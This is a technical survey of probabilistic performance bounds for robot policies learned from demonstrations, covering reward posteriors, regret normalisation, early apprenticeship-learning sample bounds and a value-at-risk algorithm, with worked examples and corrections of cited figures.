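# High-confidence performance bounds for policies trained on inferred rewards

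## What does it mean to bound a policy's performance when the reward is unknown?

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot, or any software agent, by showing it a task instead of writing rules. A person does the task a few times, and a learning algorithm derives a way of acting from the recordings. This suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. But without a written measure of success, people can't simply score what the robot has learned.

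Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a hospital robot that learned to lift patients out of bed by watching an expert. Before using the robot, the hospital would want to know how much worse its lifting could be than the best possible by the expert's own standards, which are not recorded in the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum propose considering the standards that could plausibly lie behind the demonstrations, calculating how far short the robot would fall under each, and reporting a figure that the true shortfall very probably does not exceed. If the figure is too high, the robot asks for more demonstrations and the calculation is repeated.

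Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses "safe" in this narrow sense: a safe algorithm provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of its own output. Such an algorithm can still produce a bad lifting policy, as long as it reports that the policy may be bad.

### Policies, returns and the missing reward

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the robot's arms and the patient are), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function R that gives each state a number. A policy π assigns to every state a probability for each action. Its expected return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

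V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm knows or observes the reward function R and looks for the policy with the highest return, written Vmax(R). In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm has a set D of demonstrated state–action pairs and the MDP without its reward function, and must infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing.

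One could skip the reward and train the robot to copy the expert's action in each state, a method called behavioural cloning. Brown objects that cloning captures how the demonstrator acted but not why, so the copy may go wrong in situations the demonstrations did not cover. A more basic problem here is that we cannot measure how wrong it went without some hypothesis about the reward. The related field of high-confidence off-policy evaluation also bounds a policy's return before anyone deploys it, but it uses logs that include the rewards received. In IRL, the logs contain states and usually actions, but no rewards, and the demonstrator's policy is also unknown.

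Most of the work on these bounds assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) lists measurable properties of a state, such as whether the robot is touching the bed rail, and the weights w express how much the demonstrator cares about each. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so the form is less restrictive than it looks. A policy's value is then V(π, R) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy, so two policies can be compared using two short lists of numbers. This approach also assumes that the robot and demonstrator share the same features. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) acknowledge that this assumption is strong, though common in human–robot interaction.

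### Many rewards, one behaviour

Demonstrations cannot identify a single reward function, because infinitely many may fit any policy observed in a fixed environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the extreme case in which every state has the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

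Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state never changes which policies are best, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats that kind of uncertainty as only a matter of representation. Other kinds are dangerous because they can affect which policy is best. If the expert never bumps the bed rail, the recordings don't show whether bumping it is a nuisance or a disaster, and the best path for a robot that starts from a different position may depend on which it is.

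Preferences have the same trouble. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the ambiguity left by comparisons between trajectories as well as by demonstrations, and observes that researchers have commonly responded by adding assumptions until the data pick out a single reward. The Bayesian methods behind performance bounds do something else. They keep all the candidate rewards and weight them by plausibility:

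P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

This is Bayes' rule. The prior P(R) is the weight each reward has before any demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum use a uniform one. The reward posterior P(R | D) is the weight after them. The likelihood P(D | R) is how probable the demonstrated actions would be if R were what the person wanted, so it requires a model of the demonstrator.

Bayesian IRL, in the form that Ramachandran and Amir gave it in 2007, answers with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, someone who usually picks good actions and picks worse ones less often the worse they are. Write Q(s, a, R) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

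P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, R))

where the product runs over the demonstrated pairs (s, a) and the sum over all actions b available in s. The rationality parameter β sets how close to optimal the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the actions are random; as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. With β = 1 the demonstrator chooses the better one about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%. A reward therefore gains weight when the demonstrated actions look clearly better than the alternatives under it, and loses weight when they look like blunders. The formula is an assumption about people, and any bound computed with it inherits whatever is wrong with it.

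Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a demonstrator reveals about the reward when the learner sees its entire policy, as it would with unlimited data. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals at most which policies are optimal and, except in special cases, not how the other policies rank. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals much more, because how often it makes each mistake is evidence of how bad that mistake is. If β is known, only two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable. One, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of the state. The other shifts reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward for each action the same. Each changes every policy's return by the same amount (possibly zero), so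 the differences in return between policies, and therefore their ranking, stay the same.

That is good news only under two conditions, even if the model is right. First, the robot has to work in the same environment that the demonstrations came from. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, two rewards that fit the data equally well can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same holds if the discount factor changes, in any environment where actions make a difference. Second, the data have to be complete. A hospital will have only a handful of demonstrations, so the posterior will spread over rewards that differ on things the demonstrator would have shown with more time.

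### Regret, and the units it comes in

The quantity to bound is regret:

regret(π, R) = Vmax(R) − V(π, R)

Papers also call it policy loss or expected value difference. It is zero when π is optimal under R and positive otherwise. The policy being evaluated, π, is called the evaluation policy and can come from any source. It is usually the policy learned from the demonstrations, but an engineer may have tuned it by hand, or the robot may have learned it on another task.

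This definition is incomplete because it doesn't fix the scale of the reward. Doubling a reward doubles every policy's regret without changing which policy is best. Brown and Niekum note that rescaling the weights can give any suboptimal policy any positive regret, so a claim such as "regret is at most 0.3" is meaningless until the scale is fixed. The Boltzmann model doesn't fix it, because β and Q enter the likelihood only as a product. A demonstrator with rewards twice as large and half the β behaves identically, so we can learn about the product from the data, but not about β and Q separately.

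Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. This rules out only the reward that is zero everywhere, since any other can be rescaled to fit. The constraint also limits regret. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no feature count can exceed 10, so regret can't either.

A ceiling is still some way from a meaningful number. Trinh and colleagues, who fix the squared weights to sum to 1 instead, argue that a threshold in raw reward units is uninterpretable for the person who has to set it. They divide by the regret of a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random:

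normalised regret = (Vmax(R) − V(π, R)) / (Vmax(R) − V(πrandom, R))

Regret divided by the random policy's regret is 0 for an optimal policy, 1 for a policy as bad as random, and above 1 for a policy that does worse than random. A demonstrator can therefore ask for, say, no more than a tenth of the random policy's regret. Skalse and Abate instead divide regret by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns, which caps the measure at 1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes neither ratio.

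### Worse than whom?

Regret compares the robot's policy with the best possible policy under the demonstrator's reward. The literature also uses two other comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

A guarantee can instead be relative to the demonstrator's own performance, bounding V(πdemo, R) − V(π, R). The earliest guarantees in the field, by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and Schapire, took this form. A bound on regret covers it automatically. Whatever the reward is, the demonstrator cannot beat the optimum, so V(πdemo, R) ≤ Vmax(R), and therefore

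V(πdemo, R) − V(π, R) ≤ Vmax(R) − V(π, R) = regret(π, R)

Since the inequality holds for each reward separately, it also holds for any quantile of regret across the posterior. The converse does not hold. If the best achievable return is 10 and both the expert and the robot achieve 5, the robot matches the expert exactly but has a regret of 5. If the expert lifts awkwardly because of a bad back, a robot that lifts just as awkwardly can satisfy a guarantee relative to the expert, whereas a regret bound compares the robot with what the expert was trying to do. The two comparisons are the same when the expert is optimal.

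The stricter comparison works with partial or noisy demonstrations because it doesn't need an estimate of how well the demonstrator did. It can also include starting states that the expert never demonstrated. However, it requires more computation, because the optimal policy has to be found for every candidate reward.

Sometimes there is already a policy in service, and the question is whether the new one improves on it. For this Trinh and colleagues define the percentage improvement over a baseline:

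(V(π, R) − V(πbase, R)) / V(πbase, R)

For improvement over a baseline, the useful bound is a lower one, a gain that the new policy very probably achieves. They recommend this measure where a baseline exists and the demonstrator mainly wants to improve on it, and normalised regret where there is no baseline or the aim is to limit the loss itself. Percentage improvement makes sense only when returns are positive and zero is a meaningful reference point. If the old policy returns −6 and the new one −4, the formula gives −33%, although the new policy is better, and adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage. A policy can also improve greatly on a weak baseline and still have high regret, as when a robot does 50% better than a very poor lifting routine but still lifts badly.

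### From a posterior to a single number

Each candidate reward gives the evaluation policy a different regret, so the posterior over rewards turns into a distribution over regrets. The standard summary comes from finance. Value-at-risk at level α is the α-quantile of that distribution, the smallest number z for which

P(regret(π, R) ≤ z | D) ≥ α

At α = 0.95, the policy's regret is at most z under rewards that hold at least 95% of the posterior probability. For returns, where low values are bad, the bound is the matching low quantile. Brown and Niekum note that finance commonly uses levels of 0.9 and above, and that the choice should depend on how catastrophic failure would be and how risk-averse the user is.

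Papers often report a confidence level, 1 − δ, alongside α, but the two measure different things. In realistic problems nobody can write the posterior down, so an algorithm estimates the quantile from a finite sample of rewards drawn from it. The confidence level, typically 95%, accounts for the chance that this sample makes the estimate too low. More computing can shrink δ, but it doesn't change the share of the posterior beyond α or correct a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

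Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how large the regret gets beyond the quantile. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) captures this by averaging regret over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. Brown and Niekum chose value-at-risk because it is familiar and easy to compute from samples, and they list CVaR among the measures that could replace it.

### A shortcut and a detour

A simplified version of a task from Brown and Niekum illustrates these quantities. In their task, a robot crosses a floor of white and red tiles to reach a goal. A single demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not by how much, and the robot must then reach the goal from a different starting point. In the simplified version, which uses invented numbers and no discounting, the robot can take a shortcut across 2 white and 2 red tiles or a detour across 6 white ones. Each white tile gives a reward of −1. After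 the demonstrations, the posterior probability is 0.85 that each red tile also gives −1, 0.12 that it gives −3, and 0.03 that it gives −20.

| Cost of a red tile | Posterior probability | Total cost, shortcut | Total cost, detour | Regret, shortcut | Regret, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 42 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The shortcut's regret is 0 with probability 0.85 and at most 2 with probability 0.97. Its 0.95 quantile is therefore 2, but its 0.99 quantile is 36, because reaching 0.99 requires including the last row. The detour's regret is 0 with probability 0.15 and never more than 2, so both quantiles are 2.

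| Summary of regret | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 1.32 | 1.70 |
| Value-at-risk at 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Value-at-risk at 0.99 | 36 | 2 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 22.4 | 2 |

The shortcut is better under the most probable reward (the MAP reward) and has lower average regret. Value-at-risk at 0.95 is the same for both routes, but at 0.99 it is much lower for the detour. The shortcut's CVaR is already high at 0.95, because the worst 5% of the posterior consists of 3% where regret is 36 and 2% where it is 2, which average 22.4. If the high red-tile penalty were 200 instead of 20, the shortcut's value-at-risk at 0.95 would still be 2, while its CVaR would rise to about 238.

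The tie at 0.95 depends on setting the penalty for a white tile to 1 under every hypothesis. If we instead follow Brown and Niekum's convention and rescale each reward so that the two tile penalties sum to 1, the shortcut's three regrets become 0, 0.5 and about 1.71, and the detour's become 1, 0 and 0. Value-at-risk at 0.95 is then 0.5 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour, so the shortcut wins. At 0.99 the detour still wins, but by 1 to 1.71 instead of 2 to 36. Normalising by a random policy's regret can shrink the differences further. If the random policy chooses between the two routes by tossing a coin, the wrong route always has exactly twice the random policy's regret, whatever the penalty for a red tile, so the large loss in the last row looks no worse than the small loss in the first.

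None of these conventions is wrong. Each holds a different quantity equal across hypotheses (the reward for a white tile, the sum of the tile rewards, the harm done by acting at random), and we cannot choose between them from behaviour alone. The unit of a bound therefore matters as much as the percentage. In the hospital, a mistake is a nuisance under one possible reward and an injury under another. A unit that scales the injury down to the size of the nuisance would hide how serious a mistake could be, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

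## Why were the first guarantees for learning from demonstrations too loose to use?

The first performance guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning did not use a probability distribution over rewards. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can do nearly as well as the demonstrator just by reproducing the demonstrator's expected feature counts, without working out what the demonstrator wants.

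### Matching feature counts

Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1. A policy's return is w · μ(π), so for any such reward

|V(πdemo, R) − V(π, R)| = |w · (μ(πdemo) − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(πdemo) − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(πdemo) − μ(π)‖₂

where ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a list of numbers. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 have length at most 1. If the two lists of feature counts are within ε of each other, the returns are within ε under every linear reward, including the true one. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal for this to work.

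Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. When no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε, some mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. The robot runs the mixture by picking one policy at random before each attempt and following it throughout. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over these random picks, and a single policy can do worse.

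### From counts to numbers of demonstrations

The learner has to estimate μ(πdemo) by averaging the discounted feature counts of m demonstrated trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of m independent quantities between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than τ is at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). A discounted feature count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. With k features, the probability that at least one of the scaled averages is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

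Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for this sampling error and half for imperfect matching. Setting the total probability of failure to δ then gives a sufficient number of trajectories:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the tolerated shortfall as a fraction of the largest possible one. Halving it quadruples the number of demonstrations.

In the original experiments, the algorithm worked with far fewer demonstrations than its guarantee required. In a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. By the formula, it would take about 100,000 to guarantee with 95% confidence a shortfall of no more than a tenth of the maximum. In a driving simulator, one two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles.

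### A guarantee that lets the learner beat the expert

The reckless driver shows another limitation. Matching feature counts ties the learner to the demonstrator from both sides, so it does almost as well as a good expert and almost as badly as a poor one. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, for instance that collisions are bad and speed is good. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the non-negative weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. Call the value of this game v*. It is never negative, since the learner can always at least match the expert. Their algorithm returns a policy with

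V(π, R) ≥ V(πdemo, R) + v* − ε

When v* is large enough to outweigh ε, the learner must outperform the expert. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both rates exactly. Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed, hit no cars and never left the road.

This improvement depends on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who is unsure can include both the feature and its negative, but v* is then zero and the learner goes back to imitating. The guarantee also weakens when no linear combination of the features matches the true reward. If the best one misses by up to 0.05 in some state, the guarantee weakens by as much as 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, where the largest possible loss is 10.

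The number of demonstrations barely improved. Ignoring approximation errors, Syed and Schapire's requirement is

m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire's bound replaces the factor 2k with 18, which is an improvement only when there are more than nine features. They believed that their analysis of the sample size also applied to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and later papers have applied it to that algorithm.

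### Bounds larger than the worst possible loss

One can also fix the number of demonstrations and solve these formulas for ε. Brown and Niekum did this for 200 random navigation tasks on 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and reported the resulting 95% confidence bounds on the loss of Abbeel and Ng's learner.

These tasks have features between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so the ceiling of 10 on regret applies.

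| Demonstrations | Bound as Brown and Niekum report it | Bound recomputed from their stated settings | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142.59 | 101.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 63.77 | 45.6 | 10 |
| 9 | 47.53 | 34.0 | 10 |

The reported figures differ from the recomputed ones because they match a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.95, which corresponds to 5% confidence. Brown and Niekum state a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.05. All three reported bounds are still uninformative, because they exceed 20, the largest possible loss at a discount factor of 0.95. They were correct in every trial for the same reason.

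With the stated settings, the bound rules nothing out until 104 demonstrations, when it first drops below 10. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.9372, the average bound that their own posterior-based method gave after one demonstration. The stated settings give about 11,800. The gap is large either way, but part of it arises because the posterior relies on a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need.

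Trinh and colleagues made the same comparison for gridworlds in terms of demonstrations needed. At a threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. At a threshold of 0.5, the bounds require 64,963 and 146,166, respectively.

They label these thresholds as normalised regret, but the figures follow from the formulas with four features, a discount factor of 0.95 and ε equal to the threshold in raw units of return. The two scales coincide only if a random policy's regret happens to be 1. If it were 5, a normalised regret of 0.1 would be a raw loss of 0.5, and Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 65,000 demonstrations instead of 1.6 million. The units of data differ too, since a demonstration is one action in one state in Trinh and colleagues' gridworlds but a whole trajectory in the older formulas. The exact ratio between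 the methods therefore doesn't mean much, but even 65,000 demonstrations would be impractical for a task like lifting a hospital patient.

### The worst-case feature-count bound

Some of this looseness comes from the way the proofs fit together, and a more direct argument removes it. Brown and Niekum ask which reward would make the evaluation policy look worst next to the demonstrator:

maximise w · (μ(πdemo) − μ(π)) subject to |w₁| + … + |wₖ| = 1

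Each unit of weight contributes at most the difference in counts on the feature it goes to. The maximum therefore puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, with whichever sign favours the demonstrator. The worst-case feature-count bound is simply that difference:

maxᵢ |μᵢ(πdemo) − μᵢ(π)|

It never exceeds the Euclidean distance that Abbeel and Ng used.

To make this hold with a finite number of demonstrations, we can add Hoeffding's margin for the estimated counts, √(ln(2k/δ)/(2m)) / (1 − γ). In Brown and Niekum's setting, the margin is 17.0 after one demonstration, 7.6 after five and 5.7 after nine, exactly a sixth of the recomputed figures in the table. The bound can therefore fall below the maximum loss of 10 after three demonstrations instead of 104. It is still a poor bound, because reducing the margin to 1 takes 289 demonstrations, and the difference in counts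 must be added to the margin.

Brown and Niekum used the bound without the margin as their baseline. It never fell below the true loss for policies learned from optimal demonstrations, but it sometimes did when they gave only one demonstration and corrupted the evaluation policy in a growing number of states. One trajectory from one starting state gives a noisy estimate of the demonstrator's average over all nine starting states in those grids.

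The bigger weakness is that the bound can rest on an implausible reward. In the simplified tile-crossing task without discounting, suppose the demonstrator takes the detour over 6 white tiles while the robot takes the shortcut over 2 white and 2 red. The counts differ by 4 on white tiles and by 2 on red, so the bound is 4. The reward that produces this bound gives +1 for every white tile and 0 for every red one. But a demonstrator with that reward would pace up and down on the white tiles instead of walking to the goal. If neither kind of tile can have a positive reward, the largest possible loss is 2, which occurs when white tiles give 0 and red tiles give −1.

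The demonstrator's choices contain evidence against the hypothesis that it values white tiles highly, but feature counts lose this evidence because they record how often each feature occurred but not which alternatives the demonstrator rejected. The calculation also needs complete trajectories, so it cannot use isolated actions. Like any comparison with the demonstrator, it bounds regret only if the demonstrator is optimal.

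### Keeping every reward that fits

Later theoretical work again uses the demonstrator's choices, still without a prior. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The learner tries to estimate the whole set instead of picking one reward from it.

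For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, the set has an explicit form, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. Every feasible reward for taking action a in state s at step h has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − penalty(s, a)

where V is any function of the state and step, s′ is the next state, and the penalty is zero for actions the expert sometimes takes and any non-negative number for the others. (They also cap rewards between −1 and 1.) The V terms are a form of potential shaping and don't affect regret, so a policy's regret under a feasible reward is exactly the total penalty that it expects to incur.

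A policy that only takes actions the expert takes in the same state and step therefore has zero regret under every feasible reward. For any other policy, regret varies widely across the feasible set. The penalties for departing from the expert can all be zero, which makes every policy optimal, or they can be as large as the cap on rewards allows, which makes the worst-case regret large. So even a robot that knew the feasible set exactly would know that copying an optimal expert is safe, but little about how much reward it could lose by acting differently.

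The sample-complexity results concern a different question, namely how much data it takes to estimate this set. Metelli and colleagues' 2023 analysis lets the learner query any state and action and see both a next state and the expert's choice. It counts an estimate as accurate to ε if every reward in the true set has a reward in the estimated set within ε of it at every state, action and step, and vice versa. With S states and A actions, any algorithm that achieves this with probability 1 − δ on every problem needs a number of queries of order

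H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

Querying everything equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. For a grid of 81 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 2.7 billion, not counting a constant factor that the theory doesn't specify. Here the learner has to learn the transition probabilities, which Abbeel and Ng assume it knows, so the two results aren't directly comparable. If it knew them, and also knew that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, observing the expert once in each state at each step would determine the set exactly.

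The expression grows with the square of the number of states, which makes it unusable for large problems. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) addresses this limitation. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) studies learners that have only a fixed set of recordings and cannot query anything. It replaces the feasible set with two targets, a smaller set inside it and a larger set around it. The larger set is the natural choice for a safety bound, because a worst case over the smaller set could miss the true reward.

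These results do not yet bound an apprentice's regret. If two rewards differ by at most ε at every step, the best policy for one loses at most 2Hε under the other, so an accurate estimate of the true reward would be enough. But accuracy for sets guarantees only that some member of the estimated set is close to the true reward, without identifying which. An apprentice could pick the reward that is zero everywhere, which is always feasible, and then follow any policy. Metelli and colleagues describe their approach as postponing the choice of reward. The 2021 work also examines how estimation errors affect the performance of a policy trained on the recovered reward in a new environment, but that analysis still requires choosing the reward.

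The distance between sets of rewards can also overstate regret. Metelli and colleagues show that if rewards may depend only on the state, as in the feature-based work above, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can shift the feasible set by at least 1. In their example, an action leads to one of two states. The first is slightly more likely in the true environment, but the second is slightly more likely in the estimate, so the estimated set has the two states' rewards in the wrong order. Because the two states are almost equally likely, acting on the wrong order causes almost no regret.

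One way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that the expert's actions beat the alternatives by at least some margin β. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) lists upper and lower bounds by Komanduru and Honorio for problems of this kind. However, the margin brings back the same instability, and this approach still assumes the expert is optimal.

Most of this theory assumes an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds demonstrators who perform less well, and proves that the learner then faces a statistically harder problem than with a single expert, but it still assumes that one of the experts is optimal. Human demonstrators are not optimal, yet a reward belongs to the feasible set only if it makes every action the expert takes with probability above zero a best choice. If a tired nurse occasionally bumps the bed rail, and bumping it really is harmful,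 the set excludes the true reward.

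## How is a value-at-risk bound computed from a reward posterior?

When the demonstrator makes a mistake, the posterior probability of the true reward falls, but not to zero. It falls further if the mistake loses more reward. Brown and Niekum presented an algorithm at the 2018 AAAI conference that computes a performance bound from the posterior.

### The algorithm

The user supplies the task without its reward function, the demonstrations, an evaluation policy π, the rationality parameter β, and the two levels α and δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

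1. Draw n reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ from the posterior.
2. Compute the regret of the evaluation policy under each one, Xᵢ = Vmax(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ).
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest, Z₁ ≤ Z₂ ≤ … ≤ Zₙ.
4. Return Z_k, where the position k depends only on n, α and δ.

The first step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each iteration proposes slightly different reward weights, solves the task for them to get the action values in the Boltzmann likelihood, and either moves to them or stays put depending on how their likelihood compares with that of the current weights. Brown and Niekum keep the absolute values of the weights summing to 1 by shifting a little weight between pairs of features at each proposal. Solving the task again for every proposal is the most computationally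 demanding part of the method.

Computing the regrets takes very little computation beyond the sampling. As Brown points out, the sampler already found Vmax(Rᵢ) when it computed the likelihood. For a linear reward, V(π, Rᵢ) is the dot product of the sampled weights and the policy's expected feature counts, which we compute only once. We can reuse the same sampled rewards to bound a second policy.

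### Which value in the sorted list?

An upper bound on the α-quantile has to come from further up the list than the value a fraction α of the way up. That value, the 950th of 1,000 regrets at α = 0.95, is only an estimate of the quantile. With 1,000 independent samples, it lies above the true 0.95 quantile only about 46% of the time.

Let ν be the true α-quantile of regret under the posterior. Each sampled regret falls below ν with probability α, so if the samples are independent, the number that fall below ν follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The j-th smallest regret lies above ν exactly when no more than j − 1 of the samples fall below ν. Therefore

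P(ν < Zⱼ) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, j − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. The right k is the smallest j for which this sum reaches 1 − δ.

The derivation treats regret as continuous but makes no other assumption about the shape of its distribution. In practice, many samples may have a regret of exactly zero, because the same policy is optimal under many rewards. These ties can only reduce the probability that a sample falls strictly below ν, so Z_k is still at least ν with the stated confidence.

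The 2018 algorithm replaces the binomial sum with a normal approximation, which has mean nα and standard deviation √(nα(1 − α)):

k = ⌈ nα + z √(nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 at δ = 0.05, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.89, so

k = ⌈ 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 ⌉ = ⌈ 960.84 ⌉ = 961

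The algorithm returns the 961st value, which is the 40th largest regret in the sample.

The exact binomial sum gives the 961st value a confidence of 94.0%, slightly less than the 95% requested. The main cause is the sum used in the 2018 derivation, not the normal curve. The derivation adds the binomial probabilities up to j instead of j − 1, which moves the answer down by one position. The 962nd value has a confidence of 95.7%.

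Brown's 2020 dissertation corrects the sum and finds k with an inverse binomial function from a standard software library, which returns 961 for this example. That is correct in Python, where list positions start at zero and position 961 holds the 962nd value. In a language where positions start at one, it would again be one position short.

This hardly matters with 1,000 samples, but it can with few. With 30 samples and α = 0.95, the 2018 formula returns the largest sample, which has a 79% chance of exceeding the true quantile. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) cites a theorem that limits the error of the normal approximation to 0.7655/√(nα(1 − α)). For 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, this limit is 11 percentage points, more than twice δ, so it is too loose to be of much use. The exact sum is easy to compute and avoids the approximation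 error.

### How many samples does it take?

The largest regret in the sample is the most cautious value the algorithm can return. It fails to reach ν only if all n samples fall below ν, which happens with probability αⁿ. A valid bound therefore needs

1 − αⁿ ≥ 1 − δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln α

At δ = 0.05, this means at least 59 independent samples for α = 0.95, 299 for α = 0.99 and 2,995 for α = 0.999. With fewer, even the largest regret in the list doesn't give the requested confidence.

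A bound from the minimum number of samples is valid but may be very loose. In the simplified tile-crossing task, the shortcut's 0.95 quantile is 2, but 3% of the posterior gives it a regret of 36. With 59 samples, the algorithm returns the largest sampled regret, which is 36 in about 83% of runs. With 1,000 samples, it returns the 961st smallest, which is 36 only if at least 40 of the samples are 36. That happens in about 4% of runs, and the rest report a bound of 2.

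These counts assume independent samples, but MCMC produces each reward by making a small change to the previous one. Neighbouring samples therefore tend to have similar regrets, and together they contain less information than independent draws. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further step, 1,000 samples are worth about 333 independent ones. The number falling below ν then varies √3 times as much, and the confidence of the 961st value drops from 94% to about 81%. To get back to 95%, we would need roughly the 971st value.

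Brown and Niekum reduce the correlation by keeping only some of the samples. In their gridworld experiments, they ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every 20th reward after that, which leaves about 495. At α = 0.99, the 2018 formula then picks the 494th value, so each bound is the second-largest regret in the sample. If the walk never reached some region of plausible rewards, neither thinning the samples nor changing k can correct for the missing rewards.

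### What do α and δ promise?

α is a share of the posterior and δ covers only sampling error, but the two are easy to run together. The slides for Brown and Niekum's 2018 talk have a robot announce "I'm 95% confident my performance is ε-close to optimal", which could refer to either. Terminology also varies between papers. Trinh and colleagues call α a confidence parameter when they define a sufficient set of demonstrations, and then compute a 95% confidence bound on the α-quantile. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which bounds returns from below, uses δ for the share of the posterior that it excludes and reports the plain δ-quantile of the sampled returns as a "1 − δ confidence" bound. That figure includes no allowance for sampling error, so "95% confidence" there corresponds to α = 0.95 in the earlier work.

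If the model is right, then given the demonstrations, the true reward is one more draw from the same posterior as the samples. When its regret is ranked with those of 1,000 independent samples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions. The true regret is therefore no larger than the 961st smallest sampled regret with probability at least 961/1,001, or 96.0%. Combining α and δ by multiplying 0.95 by 0.95 would wrongly suggest that the bound holds only 90% of the time.

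This 96% is an average over all the rewards that might have been the true one, weighted by their probability. For any particular reward, the bound may hold always or never. In the tile-crossing task, suppose the true penalty for a red tile is 20. The shortcut's regret is then 36, but the 0.95 quantile is still 2. If the demonstrator gives the same demonstration every time, repeating the procedure produces a bound that is too low almost every time. The algorithm has made no error, since 97% of the posterior does give a regret of 2 or less, but the true reward is in the remaining 3%.

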